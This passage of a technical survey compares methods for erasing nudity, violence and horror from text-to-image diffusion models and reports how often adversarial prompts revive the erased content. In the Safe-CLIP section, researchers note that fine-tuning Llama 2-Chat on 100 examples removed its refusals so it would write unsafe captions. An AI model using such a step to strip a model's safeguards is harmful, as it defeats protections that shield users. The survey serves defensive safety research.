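This resembles SafeGen's target, with the difference between the pictures scaled to suit the noise level. The denoiser has to match this target both with the picture's prompt and with a blank one. Another loss term trains the denoiser's predictions for the clothed picture to match the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues tested the parts of this loss by erasing Van Gogh's style. When they trained only with prompts, the attack that bypasses the prompt still recovered the style in 66 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for the original model. Training only with blank prompts reduced this to 2 percent, and using both reduced it to zero. This supports SafeGen's central idea that removing the ability to form a picture requires training without text. Adding the term for clothed or otherwise harmless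 pictures improved image quality, lowering FID from 22.0 to 14.7.

The team then kept the whole loss and changed only which layers it trained. This is the most direct comparison of the two components, because the data and the training target stay the same. The recovery rates in the last two columns show how often an attack brought back the style, either by searching for a new prompt or by using no text.

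| Layers trained | Weights | Recovered with a new prompt | Recovered without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 million | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 44.0 million | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 million | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Both kinds of attention | 93.5 million | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Training the same matrices that UCE edits (first row) gave the weakest protection against the attack without text and the worst FID. Training only self-attention did better on both, though 3 of 50 attempts with a new prompt still succeeded. Training both kinds of attention stopped both attacks. The comparison covers one painter's style and doesn't use UCE's formula, so it doesn't show that UCE would damage pictures as much.

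For nudity, Xiang and colleagues trained a tenth of the weights outside cross-attention, chosen by how strongly they affected the loss. Nudity on ordinary prompts fell from 35.6 percent to zero. The attack without text also had a success rate of zero, compared with more than 40 percent against both UCE and MACE. FID worsened from 14.0 to 15.5, while the CLIP score stayed at 26.6. The researchers used a language model that can interpret pictures to check for nudity, because NudeNet had raised so many false alarms. In some pictures the people were dressed, as in the training examples, but in others a blur covered the body, much as with SafeGen.

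## Safe-CLIP, AdvUnlearn and TEA: changing the text encoder

UCE, SafeGen and the other weight edits described so far all change the denoiser. A developer can instead retrain the text encoder, so that a request for nudity reaches the denoiser as a request for something harmless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give two practical reasons for doing so. The text encoder has fewer parameters than the U-Net, so it needs less training. Several models may also share an encoder, so one edited copy can serve them all.

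Another reason to change the text encoder is that models seem to store some concepts in one small part of it. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, build on work by Basu and colleagues, who traced styles and objects to the first block of CLIP's text encoder but found the same information spread across many layers of the U-Net. This argument is weaker for nudity. When Lee and colleagues tested Basu's method, which edits one matrix in that first block, nudity on I2P's sexual prompts fell from 24.8 to 7.1 percent, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. They suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style, because it emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and exposed skin.

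### Safe-CLIP: moving unsafe captions towards safe ones

CLIP has a picture encoder as well as a text encoder. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, retrained the two encoders so that an unsafe caption would land where a harmless version of it used to be:

$$T(t^*) \approx T(t) \approx T_0(t)$$

Here $t^*$ is the unsafe caption, $t$ is its harmless counterpart, $T_0$ is the original text encoder and $T$ is the retrained one. The same condition applies to pictures.

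This requires matched examples, which the researchers had to make. Their dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 training examples, each with a harmless picture and caption from COCO and an unsafe version of both. The language model Llama 2-Chat wrote the unsafe captions, covering the twenty themes on Schramowski and colleagues' list, and an unrestricted image model generated the unsafe pictures. Llama 2-Chat normally refuses such requests, but fine-tuning it on 100 examples was enough to overcome the refusals.

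Training combines four losses. One rewards the unsafe caption for pointing in the same direction as the harmless one:

$$-\cos\left(T(t^*),\, T_0(t)\right)$$

Another loss makes the unsafe caption match its harmless picture better than it matches other pictures. The remaining two apply the same kinds of comparison to harmless captions to preserve their original embeddings. Each of the four losses has a counterpart for pictures, although Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. The researchers trained LoRA modules and merged them into the encoders' weights.

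Safe-CLIP was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, with each version's own text encoder retrained. The table gives the share of pictures that NudeNet or Q16 flagged.

| Model | I2P, sexual | I2P, all | ViSU, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 24.8% | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Version 1.4 with ESD-u, "nudity" | 17.7% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
| Version 1.4 with Safe-CLIP | 15.9% | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| Version 2.0 | 26.5% | 36.9% | 30.2% |
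| Version 2.0 with Safe-CLIP | 11.8% | 17.2% | 2.2% |

Safe-CLIP did far better on ViSU than on I2P. The ViSU test captions came from the same language model as the training captions, and they usually describe unsafe content explicitly. GPT-3.5 classified 79 percent of them as unsafe, compared with 14 percent of I2P prompts. Safe-CLIP therefore seems good at neutralising explicit wording but much worse at handling prompts that lead to unsafe pictures indirectly.

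The rows without Safe-CLIP are also relevant to filtering. In those rows, version 2.0 was no safer than 1.4, even on sexual prompts, where earlier comparisons had found it slightly safer.

Image quality fell slightly. On COCO captions, FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7 and the CLIP score fell from 0.266 to 0.259. A strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced quality more, with an FID of 19.2 and a CLIP score of 0.239, but it also reduced the share of flagged images on I2P further, to 13.5 percent. Because developers also use CLIP for search and classification, *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which describes a later method trained on ViSU, also reports performance on 11 image-recognition benchmarks.

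### AdvUnlearn: training against inputs that revive the concept

Safe-CLIP learns from ordinary sentences, and nothing in its training prepares it for prompts that someone has constructed to get around it. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with AdvUnlearn, which borrows adversarial training from work on image classifiers. The method alternates between two steps. It first searches for an input that still revives the concept in the current model, then trains the model against that input:

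$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c')$$

The inner problem finds the most effective input, $c^*$, for the current weights $\theta$. The outer problem changes the weights so that this input stops working. The outer loss is ESD's loss with $c^*$ in place of the concept's name, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

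AdvUnlearn doesn't need a set of images. Its ordinary prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of [object]", with objects from COCO. A language model first removed any phrases that might lead to nudity. Without this step, attacks on the finished model succeeded 38 percent of the time instead of 21 percent, presumably because some of the phrases had trained the model to preserve the concept it was supposed to unlearn.

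The researchers chose the text encoder by experiment. The next table shows how often an attack not used in training recovered nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Part trained | Successful attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
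| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Adversarial training of the U-Net made the model more resistant to attacks but degraded its images, and adding protection for ordinary prompts removed most of that resistance. Applying the same method to the text encoder instead cut successful attacks by two thirds and slightly improved FID. The protection is still necessary there, because training the encoder with ESD's loss alone ruined images from ordinary prompts.

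AdvUnlearn also makes pictures match their prompts less well, damage that FID doesn't measure fully. It lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while ordinary ESD lowered it only to 0.302. A stronger penalty on changing how the model handles ordinary prompts raised the score to 0.300, but attacks then succeeded 37 percent of the time. Erasing narrower concepts did less damage. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, the CLIP score was 0.308 and attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required more layers.

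AdvUnlearn's nudity edit also seems to remove more than nudity. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, tested AdvUnlearn on I2P's violent prompts. Q16 flagged 9 percent of the pictures, compared with 42 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The quality scores are identical to those in their nudity test, so they apparently used the same edited model. A developer may welcome less violence, but an edit this broad probably affects harmless content too.

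The search for attacks also makes training slow. Each of the 1,000 rounds takes about 79 seconds on one workstation graphics card, for a total of 22 hours. Replacing the 30-step search with a single step cuts training to about three and a half hours, but attacks on the resulting model succeed 29 percent of the time.

### Embedding distortion and TEA: training in seconds

Two later methods skip the search. Ahn and Jung's DES (Distorting Embedding Space) trains the encoder in 90 seconds on 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt with the least similar vector, subtracts some of the direction that represents "nudity" from that vector, and trains the encoder to produce the result for the unsafe prompt. Other losses keep the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values and train the encoder to represent the word "nudity" as it does an empty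 prompt.

On I2P, DES reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 851 to 16, compared with 27 for AdvUnlearn and 404 for Safe-CLIP. DES also had a better CLIP score than AdvUnlearn (25.5 against 23.8, with 26.5 for the original model). But because DES is designed to use dissimilar targets, a request for nudity may produce an unrelated picture, such as a painting of a fox.

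In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of the scene. A language model wrote 50 prompts describing nudity and five harmless alternatives, called anchors, for each. One anchor for "topless woman in garden" is "woman in floral summer dress in garden". These 250 pairs of prompt and anchor are the whole training set.

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) trains the text encoder against a small network, the discriminator, which learns to classify the encoder's vectors as coming from nudity prompts or anchors. The encoder is then updated so that the discriminator classifies nudity prompts as anchors. A second loss keeps the anchors' vectors close to those from the original encoder. Without it, training could also make the two groups alike by moving the anchors towards nudity. Training takes about five seconds on an A100.

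A mathematical bound motivates this design:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

$R_{\text{concept}}$ is the chance that a nudity prompt produces nudity, and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ is the same chance for an anchor. $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the share of nudity prompts flagged by the classifier that best separates the two groups of vectors, minus the share of anchors it flags. If anchors never produce nudity and this classifier flags 90 percent of nudity prompts and 10 percent of anchors, at most 80 percent of nudity prompts can produce nudity. If training brings the flagged shares to 52 and 48 percent, the limit drops to 4 percent.

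The bound covers only prompts like those in the training set. It does not cover adversarial prompts, so the evidence that TEA resists them comes from experiments.

One experiment supports aligning every word in the prompt. As with MACE, the difficulty is that words that don't name the concept can still carry traces of it, such as "forest" in "a nude woman in a forest". When the researchers aligned only the words that named the concept, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent when they aligned every word. Safe-CLIP's losses compare one summary vector per caption, while the denoiser reads a vector for every word. This difference may partly explain why Safe-CLIP is easier to attack.

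Farashah and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using three published sets of adversarial prompts. They give no FID for the original model, evidently because they used its images as the reference.

| Method | Successful attacks, average | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | – | 31.45 | – |
| Safe-CLIP | 56.0% | 10.34 | 31.10 | not given |
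| UCE | 43.4% | 11.75 | 31.28 | 2 seconds |
| ESD | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 | 0.7 hours |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.37 | 29.17 | 15 hours |
| DES | 1.2% | 14.08 | 30.48 | 90 seconds |
| TEA | 1.1% | 13.96 | 30.72 | 5 seconds |

The last three methods are about equally resistant, though AdvUnlearn and DES both did slightly better than TEA on one of the three sets. TEA's advantages are its short training and higher CLIP score, but it changes ordinary pictures more than ESD does, judging by FID.

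Attacks that adapt to the edited model succeed more often than these fixed prompts. In Ahn and Jung's tests, the most effective attack recovered nudity 18 percent of the time from DES and 20 percent from AdvUnlearn, compared with 61 percent from ESD and 77 percent from Safe-CLIP. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA did best against three adaptive attacks in their own comparison.

TEA can also erase several concepts at once, but this somewhat weakens related ones. After TEA erased ten celebrities, a face classifier recognised them in fewer than 1 percent of pictures. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8 to 82.6 percent.

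### Moving an edited encoder to another model

To test whether one edited encoder can work in several models, Zhang and colleagues moved AdvUnlearn's encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three others. On the closely related version 1.5, the attack success rate fell from 96 to 16 percent. On Protogen and DreamShaper, which differ more from version 1.4, it fell only from 83 to 43 percent and from 90 to 61 percent. FID worsened by about four points on both, so the weaker protection did not come with less damage to image quality.

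Newer models use several text encoders. FLUX.1, a transformer model from Black Forest Labs, takes a summary of the prompt from CLIP and the vectors for individual words from T5, a language model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses T5 and two versions of CLIP. When Farashah and colleagues trained all three of its encoders with TEA, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 42.8 to 7.5 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for DES. TEA also lowered the CLIP score much more than DES did, from 32.25 to 31.13, compared with 32.12 for DES.

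They then put two of these encoders into FLUX.1 with no further training. Successful attacks fell from 66.2 to 24.5 percent on average, but NudeNet had flagged many pictures of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. The researchers therefore checked the same pictures with LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge whether images are safe:

| Adversarial prompts | FLUX.1, NudeNet | With TEA, NudeNet | FLUX.1, LlavaGuard | With TEA, LlavaGuard |
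|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

Both detectors show a substantial reduction in unsafe content, but their estimates of how much there was to begin with differ widely. LlavaGuard's figures with TEA are low partly because it generally flags fewer FLUX.1 images as unsafe than the other detector does.

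Whether TEA beats DES on FLUX.1 is less clear. Farashah and colleagues found that attacks on DES succeeded 31.8 percent of the time, while Ahn and Jung's own average was 8.9 percent. Most of the gap comes from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, where Farashah and colleagues report 66 percent and Ahn and Jung report 11 percent. The original model's scores on those prompts also differ, so the two teams probably used different prompts or settings.

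Lee and colleagues make a much smaller change. Their method, representation misdirection, updates only the first block of CLIP's text encoder, but measures the loss at the output of the last block:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - k\,\hat r_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the last block's vector for the word at position $t$ of a prompt with $T$ positions, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction, and $k$ sets the length of the target vector. A second version replaces the random target with a meaningful one, which for nudity is the prompt's original vector minus the direction that represents nudity.

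They separated the two blocks because early layers hold features that many concepts share. When they pushed the first block's output towards random vectors, nudity almost disappeared, but the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187. When they applied the loss at the last block and used a meaningful target, nudity on I2P fell from 17.8 to 0.7 percent, and the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.306.

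Lee and colleagues also used their edited CLIP encoder, trained with random targets, in FLUX.1 and left T5 unchanged. They tested it alone and together with edits to the denoiser, including EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX.1.

| Edit to FLUX.1 | Ring-A-Bell attacks | Nudity on I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.5% | 0.308 |
| Misdirection | 37.9% | 3.2% | 0.308 |
| ESD | 41.1% | 2.9% | 0.307 |
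| ESD and misdirection | 12.6% | 2.5% | 0.306 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 2.6% | 0.305 |
| EraseAnything and misdirection | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.305 |

Misdirection alone more than halved the successful attacks, even though T5 still passed the original words to the denoiser. The combinations did much better, with almost no drop in CLIP score. Edits to the encoder and the denoiser therefore seem to fail on partly different prompts, so a developer who can change both has little reason to change only one.

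### Where the developer runs the model

Poppi and colleagues argue that their method is safer than a filter or guidance because users can't switch it off in the code. But the denoiser can still generate unsafe images, so if the weights are open, replacing the edited encoder can restore the original behaviour.

The case for these methods is much stronger when the developer runs the model and users can't access the encoder. Lee and colleagues say their method is intended for this kind of deployment, and Farashah and colleagues don't consider attackers who alter the weights. Hosting also makes attacks harder, because the adaptive attacks that recovered nudity from about a fifth of prompts need access to the model's weights. The 1 or 2 percent success rates for fixed prompts are probably a better guide to what users of a hosted service could achieve, though determined users may find new prompts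 by trial and error.

An edited encoder doesn't slow image generation, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion makes it take about one and a half times as long. TEA and DES are also quick enough to retrain whenever the developer finds a new kind of prompt that gets through.

Many services also let users upload a picture and change part of it, and the text encoder never processes that picture. Ahn and Jung tested this with a version of Stable Diffusion made for such edits. Attacks produced nudity 58 percent of the time with the original encoder, 37 percent with Safe-CLIP, 22 percent with AdvUnlearn and 20 percent with DES. NudeNet had flagged 16 percent of the uploaded pictures before any editing, so AdvUnlearn and DES let through little new nudity. The service would need a separate filter to catch nudity in the uploaded pictures.

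## Thirteen erasure methods tested side by side

In a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues ran thirteen methods on one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same prompts and the same detector. Most other results so far come from researchers who compared their own method with its rivals, each using different prompts, detectors and settings. The thirteen include three presets of Safe Latent Diffusion and both versions of ESD, each counted separately. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on violence and horror as well as nudity, while most had been tested only on nudity in their original papers.

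### Prompts, labels and the choice of detector

The benchmark combines I2P with three smaller sets of prompts: the 500 sentences from 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 prompts that put explicit phrases into a fixed template. The original model made 8,015 pictures from these prompts, and the expert annotators judged 42 percent of the pictures unsafe. Horror was the most common theme, at 22 percent of all pictures, followed by nudity at 16 percent and violence at 11 percent.

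These labels helped the team choose a detector for the edited models, since NudeNet can't detect violence or horror. Of the horror pictures the experts had identified, a classifier based on CLIP found 48 percent, MHSC, a classifier trained on unsafe images, found 16 percent, and a visual question-answering model found 95 percent. The team asked this last model whether each picture showed things such as "blood" or "exposed bone", and counted the picture as unsafe if the probability of "yes" was above one half.

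The team chose this model although it is sensitive. Judging by its published scores, roughly a quarter of the pictures it flagged as horror were false alarms. It would probably still flag some pictures even if a method removed horror completely, so a perfect score may be impossible.

### SPM, concept ablation, SelfD and SalUn

Four of the methods work in ways that differ from ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn.

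SPM, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leaves the denoiser's weights fixed and adds a very small trainable part to its layers. A layer with the matrix $W$ and input $x$ then computes

$$y = Wx + \gamma\,(v_{\text{reg}}^T x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the change that suppresses the concept, and $v_{\text{reg}}$ determines how strongly each input triggers it. Training uses a target like ESD's, plus a penalty for changing the predictions for other concepts. The factor $\gamma$ is either the CLIP similarity between the user's prompt and the concept or the share of the concept's words that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For a prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh", the CLIP similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but both words appear, so $\gamma$ is 1. For a prompt that leads to nudity without naming it, $\gamma$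 stays low and SPM does little to suppress it.

Concept ablation trains the model to draw a broader or similar concept when a prompt names the unwanted one, such as an ordinary cat for "Grumpy Cat". *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the simpler approach of training the model to get worse at reproducing pictures of the unwanted concept did more damage to closely related concepts.

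Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfD in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*. The model first generates pictures from the prompt "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt. The researchers then train only a single added vector so that the model can reconstruct those pictures from noise without the negative prompt. The vector therefore encodes what the negative prompt contributed, which the researchers call "anti-sexual". They add it at the narrowest layer of the U-Net whenever the model generates a picture.

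Chen and colleagues classify SPM and SelfD as fine-tuning, but both leave the original weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads such a model could remove the added part, much as they could delete the guidance code.

SalUn, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, chooses which weights to train. It measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on unsafe pictures and, in its usual setting, trains the half with the largest effect:

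$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)\right| \ge \gamma\right)$$

Here $D_f$ is the set of unsafe pictures, $\gamma$ is now a threshold, usually the median, and $m$ is 1 for the weights to train and 0 for the rest. Training makes the model's prediction for an unsafe prompt match its prediction for a safe one on the same noisy picture. An ordinary training loss on harmless pictures preserves the model's other outputs. When Fan and colleagues chose the weights at random, the quality of other pictures fell.

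### Erasing three themes at once

In the main test, each method had to suppress fourteen keywords at once, including "nudity", "seductive", "weapons", "exposed bone" and "disturbing". Methods that train on images received 600 images generated from these keywords. The table gives the overall erasure proportion, FID on 10,000 COCO captions, and the time to erase a single concept on one A100.

| Method | Unsafe pictures removed | FID | Training time |
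|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 91.8% | 33.4 | none |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80.2% | 27.7 | none |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 26.3 | none |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 22.2 | 10 hours |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 24.7 | 8 minutes |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.4% | 24.0 | none |
| SelfD | 55.5% | 30.0 | 6 minutes |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 | 1 minute |
| Concept ablation | 29.0% | 19.3 | 2 minutes |
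| UCE | 26.1% | 33.7 | 2 minutes |
| ESD-x | 7.9% | 18.6 | 7 minutes |
| SPM | 5.5% | 19.4 | 2.6 hours |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 | 7 minutes |

The strongest guidance during sampling removed far more unsafe content than any edit to the model's weights. Among those edits, AdvUnlearn did best but took by far the longest.

SPM's low score follows from its design, since most of the test prompts don't name the content they produce. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation.

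### Why ESD removed so little

Gandikota and colleagues reported a much larger reduction for ESD-u, 83 percent, but they erased only nudity. ESD-u also did much better when Chen and colleagues erased only nudity. With "nudity" as the only keyword, it removed 72 percent of nudity on I2P and between 71 and 85 percent on the four sets of prompts. With four nudity keywords, it removed 64 percent on I2P.

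The difference in detectors probably explains some of the remaining gap. Gandikota and colleagues counted exposed body parts, while the question-answering model also flagged "seductive" pictures. An edit that clothes a figure but keeps a suggestive pose could pass the first test but fail the second.

Violence and horror were much harder for ESD-u to erase, even one theme at a time. The next table gives the I2P results for these single-theme edits, which used the longer keyword lists or 200 training pictures. The last column gives the reduction in nudity on adversarial prompts.

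| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Nudity, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 97% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 95% | 74% | 6% |
| SalUn | 81% | 76% | 36% | 74% |
| SelfD | 73% | 61% | 36% | 10% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% | 45% | 92% |
| MACE | 65% | 57% | −14% | 92% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 5% | 49% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% | 2% | 44% |
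| Concept ablation | 47% | 79% | 27% | 4% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 40% | 17% | 11% |
| SPM | 8% | 19% | 10% | 1% |

The three results for ESD-u average about 26 percent when weighted by how often the experts found each theme on I2P. When one edit had to cover all fourteen keywords, ESD-u removed only 6 percent of unsafe pictures on I2P. So much of the drop seems to come from the broader themes, and much of the rest from combining them in one edit. The combined test is also stricter, because a picture that loses its nudity but still looks disturbing counts as a failure.

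Chen and colleagues used the learning rates and numbers of steps that the original papers recommended, and they think that not adjusting these settings for new themes hurt the results, particularly for ESD-u. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Gandikota and colleagues had greatly reduced shocking pictures by erasing twenty terms with ESD-u, using different words and other detectors to count the pictures, so ESD may handle several concepts better than the benchmark suggests. In their later paper on UCE, however, they also found UCE better than ESD at erasing several unsafe concepts at once.

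The choice of keywords matters more for some methods than for others. UCE, which edits the model's response to particular words, removed 49 percent of nudity on I2P with one keyword and 65 percent with four. For methods that learn from pictures, the number of pictures can matter even more. SalUn removed 25 percent of nudity on I2P after training on 20 pictures, 81 percent with 200 and 97 percent with 1,000. SelfD improved similarly with more pictures, while MACE and concept ablation hardly changed.

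Horror was the hardest theme for every method in the table except SPM, which removed little of any theme. Chen and colleagues point out that horror often comes from mood and atmosphere, whereas nudity and violence usually involve something concrete, such as body parts or blood. MACE increased the number of horror pictures on I2P by 14 percent. This may be because its edit distorted faces and bodies, which the detector could then have flagged as horror.

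### Results on adversarial prompts

The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues used 501 adversarial prompts covering the three themes. On these, AdvUnlearn removed 94 percent of unsafe pictures, MACE 85 percent, SalUn 56 percent, UCE 46 percent, ESD-u 24 percent and SPM 6 percent. Only the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion removed more, at 96 percent. These figures come from the single-theme edits, so they aren't comparable with the scores for fourteen keywords.

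The nudity results in the table compare the same edits on ordinary and adversarial prompts. A negative prompt removed 83 percent of nudity on ordinary prompts but only 6 percent on adversarial ones, and SelfD and concept ablation also lost most of their effect. AdvUnlearn and MACE did better on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. AdvUnlearn trains against such prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute MACE's result to its use of unsafe pictures, which lets it suppress content in the image as well as the response to words. SalUn also learns from unsafe pictures and kept most of its effect, which fits this explanation.

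### Damage to harmless pictures

On ordinary captions, MACE had by far the worst FID, 51.2. SPM's FID was 19.4, which is probably close to what the original model would get in this test, because SPM barely changes the model's output. MACE's CLIP score of 16.4 means its pictures often had little to do with the prompt. The CLIP scores reported for the other methods were all above 23.

Most of this damage came from erasing everything together. When MACE erased only nudity, its FID was 21.2 and its CLIP score was 23.9. UCE's FID was 18.9 with nudity alone and 33.7 with all fourteen keywords. MACE's result is surprising because its developers designed it to erase a hundred concepts. Their recommended settings may suit lists of celebrities or objects better than themes as broad as "disturbing".

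ESD-u had the best FID, 17.8, and Chen and colleagues recommend ESD-u and SPM when picture quality matters most. That advice is of little use for the full list of keywords, because both methods left about 95 percent of the unsafe pictures in place. For nudity alone, ESD-u reduces unsafe pictures fairly well and has good picture quality.

To test whether erasing nudity also suppresses harmless body parts, the team used NudeNet to compare sexual parts (breasts, genitals and buttocks) with harmless ones such as feet, armpits and bellies. They subtracted the reduction in harmless parts from the reduction in sexual parts, so a positive score means that a method suppresses sexual parts more than harmless ones. The medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion scored highest, at 12 percentage points, followed by ESD-x and AdvUnlearn at about 10. ESD-u scored almost zero.

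SalUn had the lowest score, −6.4, meaning it suppressed feet and bellies even more than genitals. Chen and colleagues think the model learned from SalUn's unsafe training pictures to associate the whole body with nudity. A model modified with SalUn might therefore also avoid generating harmless pictures of people, such as swimmers.

This measure has a weakness, because the difference is also small when a method removes nearly everything or hardly anything. The strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, scores only 3.8. SalUn's negative score is more informative because it means SalUn removes the harmless parts more often than the sexual ones.

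### Colours, counts and positions

A model can produce realistic pictures and still put a colour on the wrong object. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested for such mistakes after using 17 methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used two prompt collections, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, with automatic checks of colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions. One example prompt is "a green banana and a brown dog".

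They also took 200 nudity prompts from I2P and had a language model rewrite them without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They used the original prompts to measure how much nudity each method removed, and the rewritten ones to measure how well it preserved the closest harmless content. The table shows selected results. "Composition" is the average score on T2I-CompBench++.

| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Rewritten prompts | FID |
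|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.321 | 0.273 | 17.9 |
| ResAlign | 100% | 0.312 | 0.242 | 18.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.097 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.070 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.020 | 73.1 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.233 | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.248 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.173 | 18.8 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.265 | 18.0 |

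AdvUnlearn is the clearest case of damage that FID misses. Its FID was only 0.6 points worse than the original model's, but its composition score fell by more than a third. On GenEval, it drew single objects as reliably as the original model, but when a prompt named two objects, it drew both correctly 20 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the original. Komaei Koma and colleagues observed that it often left out the first object.

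SalUn did even worse. It lost about three quarters of its score on the rewritten prompts and tended to draw repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. AdvUnlearn and SalUn, two of the strongest edits in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, therefore seem to have achieved their results partly by making the model worse at following prompts in general.

Across all 17 methods, scores for the 2D positions of objects fell most, by an average of 41 percent, followed by colours at 29 percent, textures at 26 percent, numbers at 23 percent and shapes at 10 percent. The loss for positions is less dramatic than it sounds, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 placed objects correctly in only 3.3 percent of GenEval pictures before any edit. Averages can also hide damage to individual skills. UCE's composition score rose slightly because shapes improved, even though its score for positions fell by a fifth.

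Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that erasing nudity consistently trades off against preserving composition, but their results include two exceptions. ACE removed nudity from all but one of the 200 pictures with no change in the average composition score, and the version of ResAlign that favours quality removed all of it and lost only 3 percent of the score. Both still lost more than a tenth of the score on rewritten prompts, so damage to concepts near the erased one may be harder to avoid than damage to unrelated ones such as bananas and dogs.

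A poor score for one of these methods may be due as much to how a team ran it as to the method itself. EraseDiff almost destroyed the model in this study, but Chen and colleagues later added it to their benchmark and measured a CLIP score of 25.9, similar to those of mild edits. SPM removed 59 percent of nudity in this study but only 8 percent in the benchmark, probably because this study's 200 prompts refer to nudity more directly and so activate SPM more strongly.

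### Comparison with retraining on filtered data

Chen and colleagues left filtered retraining out of their main comparison because of its cost, but they tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately. The table gives its erasure proportions relative to version 1.4.

| Theme | I2P | 4chan | Lexica | Template | All four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 12.3% | −2.5% | −5.2% | −16.3% | 3.9% |
| Violence | 17.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% | −49.6% | 2.6% |
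| Horror | 4.9% | −9.7% | 2.9% | −29.5% | −1.4% |
| Any of the three | 8.7% | −6.7% | −0.6% | −14.3% | 2.2% |

The overall reduction of 2.2 percent is smaller than any of the thirteen methods achieved. The results for violence and horror are weak evidence about filtering, since Stability AI filtered only sexual content. The large increases on the template prompts may come from the new text encoder, which could have made the model better at drawing what these explicit prompts describe.

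Nudity is a fairer test of the filter, although most of version 2.1's further training used a much looser filter threshold than version 2.0 did. On I2P, version 2.1 removed 12 percent of nudity. Among the edits to version 1.4 that targeted nudity, SPM removed 8 percent and all the others removed between 42 and 81 percent.

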